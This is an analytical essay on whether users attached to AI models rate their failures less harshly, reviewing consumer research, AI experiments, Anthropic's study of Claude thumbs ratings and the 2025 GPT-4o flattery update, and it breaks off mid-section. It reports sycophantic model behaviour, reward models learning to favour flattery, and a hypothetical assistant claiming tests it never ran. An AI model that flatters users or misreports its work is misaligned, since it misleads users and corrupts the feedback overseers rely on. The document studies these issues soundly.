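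This agrees with the escalation experiments, in which people read unwelcome reports but judged them more critically. It could also be explained without bias. Someone who has owned a brand's shoes for ten years has her own evidence to weigh against one newspaper story, so she should change her mind less than a stranger would. The same applies to a user who hears that her assistant did badly on a benchmark. It applies less when she sees a wrong answer herself, because her past experience with the assistant has no bearing on whether the library adjusts for daylight-saving time.

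In a related 2001 paper, the same researchers found that when uncommitted people learned of a fault in one feature of a product, they also thought worse of features the report had not mentioned. Committed people thought worse only of the faulty feature.

This could make invested users better raters for an AI company. After one bad answer, a casual user may lose patience and give the next good answer a thumbs-down, while an invested user judges it separately. A study that counted only total thumbs-downs after a failure would classify the invested user as biased, even though she marked down the bad answer and rated the good one fairly.

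Customers with strong ties to a firm may also expect less from it after a failure. Ronald Hess, Shankar Ganesan and Noreen Klein reported in 2003 that customers who expected to keep dealing with a firm had lower expectations of how it should make amends and were more likely to think the cause was temporary. Marketing researchers call this buffering. An AI user who reacts this way might regard a wrong answer as a passing glitch and not think it worth reporting.

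### When loyalty turns

Other research finds the reverse. *Customer Betrayal and Retaliation* (2008), by Yany Grégoire and Robert Fisher, surveyed airline passengers who had complained about poor service. It defined betrayal as a customer's belief that a firm had intentionally broken the norms of their relationship. Passengers who felt betrayed were more inclined to retaliate, for example by spreading damaging accounts of the airline. The better the earlier relationship, the more strongly unfair treatment led to a sense of betrayal.

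Grégoire, Thomas Tripp and Renaud Legoux then followed people who had posted complaints on consumer websites. In *When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate* (2009), they found that the desire for revenge faded with time, but more slowly among customers who had been close to the firm. Their wish to avoid the firm also grew faster. But they responded better than other customers when the firm apologised or offered compensation.

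That study included only customers who had been angry enough to complain in public, not those who forgave the firm or quietly left, so it can't show how often loyal customers turn against a firm. Studies of surviving religious groups have the opposite problem, because researchers mostly meet the people who stayed.

A field experiment avoided this problem by creating both the relationship and the failure. For *When Good Brands Do Bad* (2004), Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel set up an online photography service and studied its users over two months. Some users had a version with a warm, sincere personality, and others had an exciting, irreverent one. Some in each group then learned that the service had lost their photo album. The failure damaged users' relationships with the sincere version, but relationships with the exciting one showed signs of revival.

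That finding may apply to AI companions, which are often warm and attentive. Warmth may make users attached enough to excuse small lapses, but it may also raise their expectations, so that a serious lapse feels like a breach of trust. However, the experiment varied the brand's personality, not the users' investment, and using a photo service for two months involves only mild attachment.

The daylight-saving mistake is unlikely to feel like betrayal, because the programmer has no reason to think anyone intended it. She might feel betrayed if the assistant claimed to have run tests it never ran, or if the company secretly moved her to a cheaper model. People can also feel betrayed when a company withdraws a model they have grown attached to, as the protest over GPT-4o showed.

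Anger of this kind makes ratings harsher without making them more accurate. The invested users in the earlier example gave good answers 4.7 stars and wrong answers 4.0. If they turn against the company and give 2.0 and 1.3 instead, they look like severe critics, but the gap is still only 0.7 stars, so their failure sensitivity hasn't changed. If they pressed thumbs-down on everything in protest, their ratings wouldn't show which answers were good.

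### Owners' ratings and independent tests

The best field evidence would compare how loyal and new owners rate products with faults that someone else has recorded. No large study of this kind seems to exist, but some research comes close. In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared average Amazon user ratings with *Consumer Reports* laboratory scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories. When two products differed in average user rating, the higher-rated one had the better test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

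Among products with equal test scores, users gave higher ratings to expensive ones and premium brands. Paying more may have made people want to approve of their purchase. But premium products may also have merits that the laboratory doesn't measure, and buyers may expect them to be better. The study averaged ratings across users, so it can't show whether the most invested owners gave the highest ratings.

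A case from the car market suggests that customers can approve of a product overall and still report its faults. In 2015, *Consumer Reports* stopped recommending Tesla's Model S after a survey in which owners reported enough problems to predict worse-than-average reliability. In the same period, 97% of owners said they would definitely buy the car again. Owners reported faults when the survey asked about specific ones, though they may have left some out, since nobody checked their reports against repair records. Loyal users might therefore answer a question such as "did this answer contain an error?" more accurately than "how good was this answer?"

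### Who writes the reviews

Most buyers never write a review, and those who do differ from the rest. In *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (2008), Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt found that book ratings on Amazon tended to fall after a book's release. They attributed this to the first buyers, who often have a special liking for the author or subject. Later buyers who rely on the early reviews are more likely to be disappointed. A company that tests a new AI model first on its keenest subscribers faces the same problem.

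People with strong opinions are also more likely to write reviews. Nan Hu, Jie Zhang and Paul Pavlou showed this in 2009 by asking every participant in an experiment to rate the same product. Most of their ratings were moderate, whereas the product's Amazon reviews clustered at the extremes. People with strong opinions are probably also more likely to click thumbs buttons, so this feedback would miss the mild disappointments that loyal users are most likely to excuse.

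Loyal customers sometimes use reviews to criticize. In *Reviews Without a Purchase* (2014), Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester matched reviews on a clothing retailer's website to its sales records. About 5% of the reviews came from customers with no record of buying the item, and these were more negative than the rest. More than 12,000 of the retailer's best customers, who averaged over 150 purchases each, wrote such reviews. Anderson and Simester suggest that some of them saw themselves as unofficial brand managers, telling the company what not to sell.

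These customers were highly invested and unusually ready to criticise, but their complaints may have been unreliable because they had apparently never owned the items. An invested AI user who took on a similar role would give the company more bad ratings than a casual user, even if each failure bothered her less.

### One pattern that would fit both findings

Buffering and betrayal are compatible if the effect of loyalty depends on the failure. Loyal people may be gentler about faults that are minor or open to interpretation, and harsher when they think someone has knowingly let them down. No single study reviewed here tests both halves of this idea in the same people, so it remains a hypothesis. It also makes any average misleading. In the following invented figures, each number is the fall in a user's rating, in stars, when an answer contains a failure:

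| | Minor or ambiguous failure | Failure that feels like betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Invested users | 0.8 | 3.5 |

If 90% of failures are minor, ratings fall by an average of 1.07 stars among invested users and 1.60 among casual users, so investment seems to make users less sensitive to failure. If half of the failures feel like betrayals, the average falls are 2.15 stars among invested users and 2.00 among casual users, so investment seems to make users more sensitive. Because the result depends on the mix of failures, two companies with identical users could run the same analysis correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

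A test would need to show the same known failures to people with different levels of investment, and separately vary how clear each failure is and whether it looks deliberate. For example, all participants could see the same AI summary, which omits an important study, and be told either that the assistant overlooked the study or that it found the study and concealed it. If invested users were more forgiving than others of the oversight but less forgiving of the concealment, that would support the hypothesis. If they were more forgiving of both, the betrayal research would be a poor guide to how people rate AI answers.

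## Controlled experiments with people using AI

Unlike most studies of believers, fans and customers, experiments with AI let researchers choose which model each person talks to and what responses they get. Recent experiments have varied how friendly a model is, whether it takes the user's side, and whether people may use AI at all. None varied the user's investment directly, so their results are only indirect evidence about commitment bias.

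### A month with a friendlier model

The largest of these experiments tested how a model made to act like a friend affects its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 3,534 UK adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it once and answered follow-up questions a month later.

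All participants used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. The vector controlled how "relationship-seeking" the model was, meaning how much it joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. Of the five strengths they used, two made the model warmer than usual, two made it colder and more formal, and one left it unchanged. They randomly assigned each person to one of these versions, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

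Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation, and answered questions about their attachment to it once a week. These are the average differences between the warm and cold versions over the month:

| | Warm versions minus cold versions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Felt understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |

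The difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The other differences were clear, though people liked the moderately warm version best and the warmest one put some of them off.

The warm versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points in the twentieth, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of the conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model. At the end, they could leave at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay, and 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who left at once.

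As separation distress grew, the warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank by more than half. If attachment simply raised ratings, they should have become more engaging. Warmth also did not affect ratings of helpfulness, which are probably the closest to what a company wants to learn from a thumbs-up on a piece of work. Reliance and helpfulness ratings also differed by topic. People who discussed personal matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

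Attachment and liking were loosely linked among individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more but felt less distress, and 23% came to like it less but felt more distress. So liking rose for about 66% of the people whose distress rose and 43% of those whose distress fell. Growing attached may have made people more generous, or people may have grown attached because they were enjoying the conversations more. But about a third of those who became more attached gave lower ratings over time, so a company couldn't assume that an attached user's ratings are inflated.

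The experiment doesn't settle whether attachment hides failures, because the researchers planted no known failures, so nobody can say what a fair helpfulness rating would have been. The steering also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests at settings somewhat beyond those the participants used, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Equal helpfulness ratings would be fair if the warm versions gave equally good advice, but would mean that people overrated them if the added sycophancy made their advice worse.

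Attachment was also an outcome of the experiment, because the researchers randomized how warm the model was, not how attached people became. A warm model changes the conversation as well as the user's attachment, so the ratings reflect both. These users had also invested little except time. They hadn't chosen the model or built anything with it, and the researchers paid them £12 an hour, which gave them a good reason to spend the time. Dissonance theory would predict little bias in such people.

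Kirk and colleagues warn that short-term preferences, the kind companies typically train on, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Contrary to the usual worry about invested users, newcomers gave the more misleading ratings of this behaviour, and a month of use brought users closer to their settled opinion.

### Feelings that carry over to a new chatbot

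Unlike those participants, who were new to the model, the people studied in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) already had an AI companion. The researchers surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, then invited those whose chat records covered more than a month to talk once a week to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1, with a short prompt telling it to listen and keep its replies brief. The first week had 110 participants, and 84 remained in the fourth.

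People's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on all 22 measures, which ranged from intelligence to attachment. On a seven-point scale, someone who had rated their companion one point higher for intelligence tended to rate Study Bot about half a point higher. If feelings about one model carry over to another like this, a company that tests a new model on its existing subscribers will partly be measuring what they thought of the old one.

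A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who answers most questions with a six will rate both chatbots highly without any feelings carrying over. Hwang and colleagues measured only associations. They didn't ask people to rate something unrelated, such as a film, though this would have helped to separate the two explanations. Either effect would largely cancel out if the same person compared the two chatbots side by side.

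The carry-over also didn't stop people from becoming disappointed with Study Bot. In the first week, people rated the intelligence of their own companions 5.8 on average and Study Bot's 5.6, but Study Bot's rating fell to 4.8 in the second. On 16 of the 22 measures, the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions grew significantly that week. It then narrowed, and by the fourth week Study Bot's intelligence rating had risen to 5.3. The researchers attribute this to people forming a relationship with the new bot. But they report that people who were less engaged with it were more likely to drop out, so the averages could have recovered partly because the least impressed people had left.

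### Advice that takes the user's side

Another set of experiments came closer to planting a known failure. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two had already appeared in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The third, added in the published version, varied whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human.

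Two of the experiments used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, then read either a sycophantic reply that endorsed their behaviour or a critical one that agreed with the forum. In the remaining experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or a critical model.

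The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined dilemma | Imagined dilemma, AI or human source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

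People rated the quality of sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher. In the first and last columns of the table, they also trusted the model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

For the imagined dilemmas, people gave higher ratings to the reply that was wrong by the forum's standard. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score that reply higher. The forum's verdict is weaker evidence of an error than a bug in a program, since a forum can misjudge a quarrel. In the live chats, nobody had judged the conflicts independently, so users may sometimes have deserved the model's support. There was also no neutral reply to compare with, so people may have disliked the criticism more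 than they enjoyed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues tried writing neutral replies, but readers often took them as support.

The participants were using the model for the first time, so they had no stake in it, only in being right. A company whose loyal users approve of sycophantic answers therefore can't attribute the approval to loyalty without checking whether new users approve of them too.

The experiments also provide weak evidence about whether keen AI users are worse at this. Some traits, including how much people used AI, were related to their ratings of the advice in general, but no tested trait significantly changed the gap between ratings of sycophantic and critical advice. That pattern looks more like a difference in leniency than in failure sensitivity. The evidence is weak because using AI a lot is different from investing in one assistant, and an experiment large enough to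 find an overall effect can still be too small to find differences between kinds of user. In the first experiment with imagined dilemmas, however, sycophantic advice did more to convince people that they were right if they already had a positive attitude to AI.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Besides rating individual answers, users form an overall opinion of how much an AI assistant helps them. One experiment compared that opinion with recorded task times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the research group METR with 16 programmers, who worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the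 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

The developers themselves reported how long they had spent on each task, and those times added up to a slowdown they hadn't noticed. Like the annotators in Wu's experiment, who defended choices they hadn't made, they gave a sincere but wrong overall account. A company that wants to know whether its assistant saves time would do better to ask users how long each job took than for their general impression.

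The trial didn't compare committed AI users with indifferent ones, so it doesn't show that commitment bias led the developers to believe, after finishing their tasks, that AI had sped them up. Commitment bias is plausible because they typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with AI models, but outsiders made the same mistake. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and both groups were further from the truth than the developers. This suggests a widespread belief about AI more than a need to justify one's own tools. Developers could also easily make this error without any bias, because they do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken in the other condition.

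The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, and METR calls them only very weak evidence. It believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because the developers who gain most from AI were the least willing to take part.

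Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too.

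This is participation bias within an experiment, because the users who depend most on AI avoid any study that takes it away and the results describe everyone else. Their reluctance doesn't show that they overrate AI, though, and by 2026 they may well have been right that it made them faster. They may also value it for reasons other than speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked how much more value people created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on, so a developer could be slower with an assistant and still have good reason to rate it highly.

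### The missing experiment

A direct test of commitment bias would randomly assign how much participants invest in an AI assistant and then plant known failures. Participants should be people who don't yet use the assistants being studied, since METR's experience suggests that heavy users may refuse to give theirs up.

Researchers could pick two assistants of similar quality, A and B, and randomly assign each person to work with one of them for eight weeks. Both groups would get the same amount of practice with AI, so neither should be better at spotting errors in general. To compare forms of investment, researchers could also randomize who sets up their assistant from scratch and who receives a finished setup, who pays for it from an allowance and who gets it free, and who recommends it in public.

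Meanwhile, experts prepare two answers to each of several dozen questions, one sound and one with a planted failure, such as a false statement about how a library handles daylight-saving time. Some failures should be plain errors and others more debatable, like the sycophantic advice about quarrels. At the end of the eight weeks, everyone rates a selection of these answers, seeing only one answer to each question. Each answer is labeled at random as coming from A or B, so the answers under the two labels are equally good.

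Labels can affect ratings by themselves. When Cheng and colleagues varied the supposed source of their advice, people rated the quality of identical replies 0.64 points higher if they thought a human had written them. Here the labels would show whether people treat a failure differently when they believe their own assistant made it. The results might look like these invented ratings out of 5:

| | Sound answer | Flawed answer | Fall |
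|---|---|---|---|
| Label names the user's own assistant | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Label names the other assistant | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Users give their own assistant an extra 0.4 stars for a sound answer and an extra 1.0 for a flawed one. If they were only lenient, both ratings would rise by the same amount. The 0.6-star difference is how much less their ratings drop from a sound answer to a flawed one because they invested in the assistant. Estimating the difference between two such drops takes many more ratings than comparing two averages.

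After each rating, the researchers could ask whether the answer contained an error. A user who says no has missed the failure, while one who says yes and still gives four stars has forgiven it. The researchers could also make ratings optional in part of the experiment, to see whether invested users leave their own assistant's mistakes unreported.

Researchers can't assign affection directly, but they could encourage it with the steering method of Kirk and colleagues. Some people would spend the eight weeks with a warm version of the assistant and others with a cold one. Because everyone would then rate the same neutrally worded answers, any difference in ratings between the groups would have to come from the earlier weeks.

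People who choose an assistant usually prefer it already, so an experiment needs to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of preference. The researchers could first ask everyone which assistant they prefer. Half of those who prefer A would then make the choice themselves, and the other half would be given A. Both groups would have the assistant they wanted, but only the first would have made a decision they might want to defend.

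To avoid survivorship bias, the researchers would also need to invite back everyone who started, including people who gave up in the second week, and pay them all the same amount for the final ratings.

Even a well-run trial would leave some uncertainty. After an assistant has been reliable for eight weeks, it may be sensible to trust it on a debatable point, so plain errors would give a clearer result. Eight weeks of paid use may also be too short to make users as invested as the freelance programmer, in which case we could infer little about her from finding no bias. For ethical reasons, the planted failures would have to be harmless, so the experiment couldn't test whether devoted users forgive dangerous medical advice.

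## Ratings collected from deployed assistants

Companies already have users who have spent a year or more with an assistant, and ratings of advice that did real harm. An eight-week trial can't produce either, and companies seldom publish data on them. One exception comes from Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, who classified 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025.

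The researchers wanted to know how often Claude might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt its opinions as their own or take actions they would regret, and whether users disliked the conversations where this could happen. They weren't looking for commitment bias.

### What the classifiers looked for

Sharma and colleagues scored each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on its potential to distort each of the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming that the government is plotting against them, their value judgements by ruling on whether their partner is a bad person, or their actions by writing a break-up message that they send unchanged. The scores are for "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

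They used the same four levels for conditions that might make distortion more likely. Two of these come close to investment:

| | Attachment | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses Claude for tasks, perhaps gratefully | Manages normally without it |
| Mild | Enjoys the chats and may think of it as a friend | Feels uneasy acting without its input |
| Moderate | Prefers it to people for emotional support | Struggles and becomes distressed without it |
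| Severe | Sense of self depends on it | Cannot function without it |

High levels of attachment and dependency are rare. In a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500.

These scales measure affection and need, but not time, money or setup work. Under the classifier's guidelines, long technical collaborations and heavy use do not count as dependency. The freelance programmer, with her eight months of instructions and expensive plan, would probably score none or mild on both scales.

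A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored the rest. On 350 scores from 50 conversations, Opus matched a human's label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku discarded 78%, including about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

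The wrong answer about daylight-saving time would probably have been excluded along with them. Even if it had been kept, faulty technical advice doesn't count as distorting someone's actions under the guidelines. The study therefore mostly covers personal advice, where failures are harder to establish than bugs are.

### Approval and regret

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all the rated conversations. The rate was higher where Opus saw moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs in the text that the distortion had actually happened:

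| What Claude may have distorted | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs it had happened | Did the user have to express regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average | No |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average | Yes |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average | Yes |

Users gave low ratings to the failures they recognised and high ratings to the ones they didn't. Someone who believes a false conspiracy theory and thanks Claude for revealing it has no reason to complain, whereas someone who immediately regrets sending her ex a message Claude wrote does. A first-day user who believed the same theory would presumably press thumbs-up too, so a high rating for a bad answer doesn't necessarily reflect loyalty.

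But much of the split follows from the definitions. A conversation counted as a distorted action only if it showed that the user had acted on Claude's guidance and either regretted it or felt it hadn't been their own judgement. Users who had just said this unsurprisingly gave low ratings.

The approval rate among everyone who acted on bad advice could be far higher. Suppose that of 100 such people, 40 regret it within the conversation and 60 never notice the problem. If 30% of the first group and 85% of the second give a thumbs-up, overall approval is 63%, but the classifier counts only the first group, so the measured rate is 30%. Regret also has to come before the rating, so the measure misses slow failures such as the daylight-saving error.

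The guidelines also exclude many people who blame themselves. A remark such as "I'm so stupid" doesn't count unless the user connects the regret to Claude. That is reasonable for measuring Claude's influence, but it means the low ratings come from people who had already decided that Claude was at fault. Misplaced self-blame is one way an invested user's complaint could go unrecorded.

A milder version of the problem affects the high ratings. The guidelines include a user who questions what Claude told him as an example of no potential for distorting beliefs. People who argue with an answer are probably less pleased with it, so a scale that lowers the score when they argue will tend to leave satisfied users at the higher levels.

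The result for value judgements is the least secure. Sharma and colleagues found no genuine case to check that classifier against, and it detected none in the random sample of 1.5 million conversations.

### No ratings by attachment

Sharma and colleagues give no figures for how attached users rated Claude. Their appendices chart how common each level of attachment and dependency was among rated conversations each month, but not the thumbs-up rate at each level. They also don't break the ratings down by length of use or subscription type.

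The data show that potential for distortion mostly rises with attachment. Conversations with such potential also get high ratings, but this doesn't show that attached users rate generously. For example, if attached users took part in 10% of these conversations and approved of 60% of them, while other users approved of 88% of theirs, the average approval rate would be about 85%. That is well above the baseline, even though the attached users would be much harsher raters.

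Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after fifty exchanges might reflect Claude's patience or its last answer more than the bad advice in the middle. They add that they don't know how the same user would have rated a better reply, so the data can't be used to measure failure sensitivity.

The raters may also have changed over the year. The thumbs-up rate rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while potential for distortion became more common. Sharma and colleagues offer three possible explanations but can't tell which is right: better models may have given people fewer basic errors to complain about, users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started rating.

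Two trends that both rise over time can seem linked even when they are not. Conversations with potential for distortion made up a larger share of the total in the later months, when users also approved of all kinds of conversations more often. If such conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards, that alone would put their approval rate about one percentage point above average. Sharma and colleagues say the pattern held across topics, but they don't describe comparing conversations from the same month.

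### A preference model without the same taste

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model's preferences matched those of users. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with a request Claude might handle badly, such as a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a reply that took over the user's judgement or confirmed a mistaken belief. Sonnet wrote 32 replies to each, Opus labelled them, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size. The share of problematic replies among those selected hardly rose or fell as the samples grew, though it should have risen if the model favoured such replies as much as the thumbs ratings suggest.

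The test used invented conversations and one company's model, and it does not show how much of that model's training came from users invested in Claude.

The printed examples also raise doubts about what counts as a failure. In one, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both replies say no and suggest what to tell the child. One gives orders and scored 1.25, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and scored 0.56. Opus classed the first reply as disempowering, but many parents would sensibly prefer it during a tantrum. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that identical advice was sometimes labeled differently because of such a phrase.

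### Heavy use and emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied the users most likely to be attached to ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

In a survey that drew 4,076 responses, heavy users of ChatGPT and the comparison group gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Automated classifiers found frequent emotional language in the conversations of only a small share of heavy users. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of attachment. A company that compared its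 heaviest users with everyone else might find no bias simply because most of the heavy users weren't attached.

The researchers also ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it most tended to report more emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so the dependence may have come first.

Conversation topic is also an unreliable sign of attachment. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that participants who discussed personal matters showed less dependence at moderate levels of use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A search for attached users that covers only intimate conversations could therefore miss people who ask an assistant only about work but have come to depend on it emotionally.

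The trial measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. It can identify people who might be biased, but it wasn't designed to test whether they judged ChatGPT's mistakes more gently.

### Who complains, and where

Anthropic thinks its thumbs ratings over-represent both very good and very bad experiences. Pressing a thumbs button sends Anthropic the full conversation, though anonymously. Someone who treats Claude as a romantic partner might well not want to share the conversation, so the most attached users may be under-represented in the ratings.

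Even the direction of the participation bias varies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, from Cisco, assumes that dissatisfied users rate more often. It cites a deployed system where only 34% of feedback was positive, though an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. The 83% comes from a statistical model, not a direct measurement of quality. But nearly 80% of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive, so dissatisfied users don't dominate the feedback on every product.

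Users are much more negative in the messages they type in the chat. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and also found that praise was rare and complaints were common, especially later in a conversation.

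The products and users differ, and so do the incentives. Typing a complaint can get the user a better answer, while pressing thumbs-down gets her nothing, so she may do only the first even if she feels no loyalty to the product. The programmer might write that the library ignores clock changes, receive a correction and give the correction a thumbs-up. She has reported the failure fully, but a company that counts only thumbs would record her as satisfied.

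Praise can be misleading for other reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to coax it further. Complaints can be unjustified too, and *WildReward* includes some from users whose requests the model had rightly refused. But refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled, so they can't account for most of the complaints.

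Many complaints do identify real faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. They asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with the complaint and 86% without it. A smaller model fixed 78% with the complaint and 43% without it.

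On 1,000 real complaints, the larger model resolved the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. This result is weaker evidence because success meant addressing what the user had complained about, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. The automatic check also agreed only loosely with human judgement on the real cases. Before running the test, the researchers had removed about half the complaints as matters of personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan.

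They took the real cases where only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem and asked the AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. It chose the successful revision 34% of the time when the larger model had written both, and 54% when the smaller model had. Users evidently notice some faults that a strong model overlooks, so when an AI judge disagrees with a loyal user, that doesn't prove the user is biased.

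All of this evidence is based on complaints. It shows that complaints are often useful, but not how many failures nobody complained about.

### Ignorance, preference or commitment

The simplest explanation for the high ratings from people who adopted false beliefs is that they did not know the beliefs were false. This explanation requires no attachment, and it fits the finding by Han and colleagues that users gave hearts to factual answers they merely perceived as correct. It may also help explain why, in a 2025 paper on ChatGPT quoted by National Review, users rated the quality of "asking" messages, which seek information or advice, higher than that of other messages. People can see at once that a draft email is clumsy, but they have to check a factual claim to find out that it is wrong. ChatGPT may also be better at answering questions than at other tasks.

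Real preference is a more convincing explanation for the thumbs-up on the bossy but sensible advice about the tantrum. A tired parent who wants a decision and gets a sound one is not mistaken to rate it well. Real preference is a poor explanation in the case of the false beliefs, because someone who believes he is under surveillance wants to know whether he really is.

Commitment bias could be adding to either effect, but the ratings can be explained without it. The low ratings after regret are evidence against an extreme version of the bias, in which devoted users excuse anything. Some of those users probably depended heavily on Claude, since the guidelines count regret about relying on it too much as a distorted action. But there is no comparison group to show whether they were more forgiving than casual users would have been.

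An attached user may miss a failure because her fondness for Claude led her to trust it too much to check. Only failures that both she and a newcomer could have noticed would show whether ignorance or fondness explains her rating.

Anthropic could partly test this with labels it already has, by comparing thumbs-up rates across levels of attachment among users who expressed regret. If the attached users still approved more often, and the gap was wider than in ordinary conversations, that would suggest lower failure sensitivity. But the comparison would miss every attached user who excused the advice and so never expressed regret.

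## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and the model's retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, and two episodes bear on whether invested users mislead the companies that listen to them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that flattered people. Four months later, OpenAI tried to replace the model, and users who had come to depend on it protested.

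### A flattering update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

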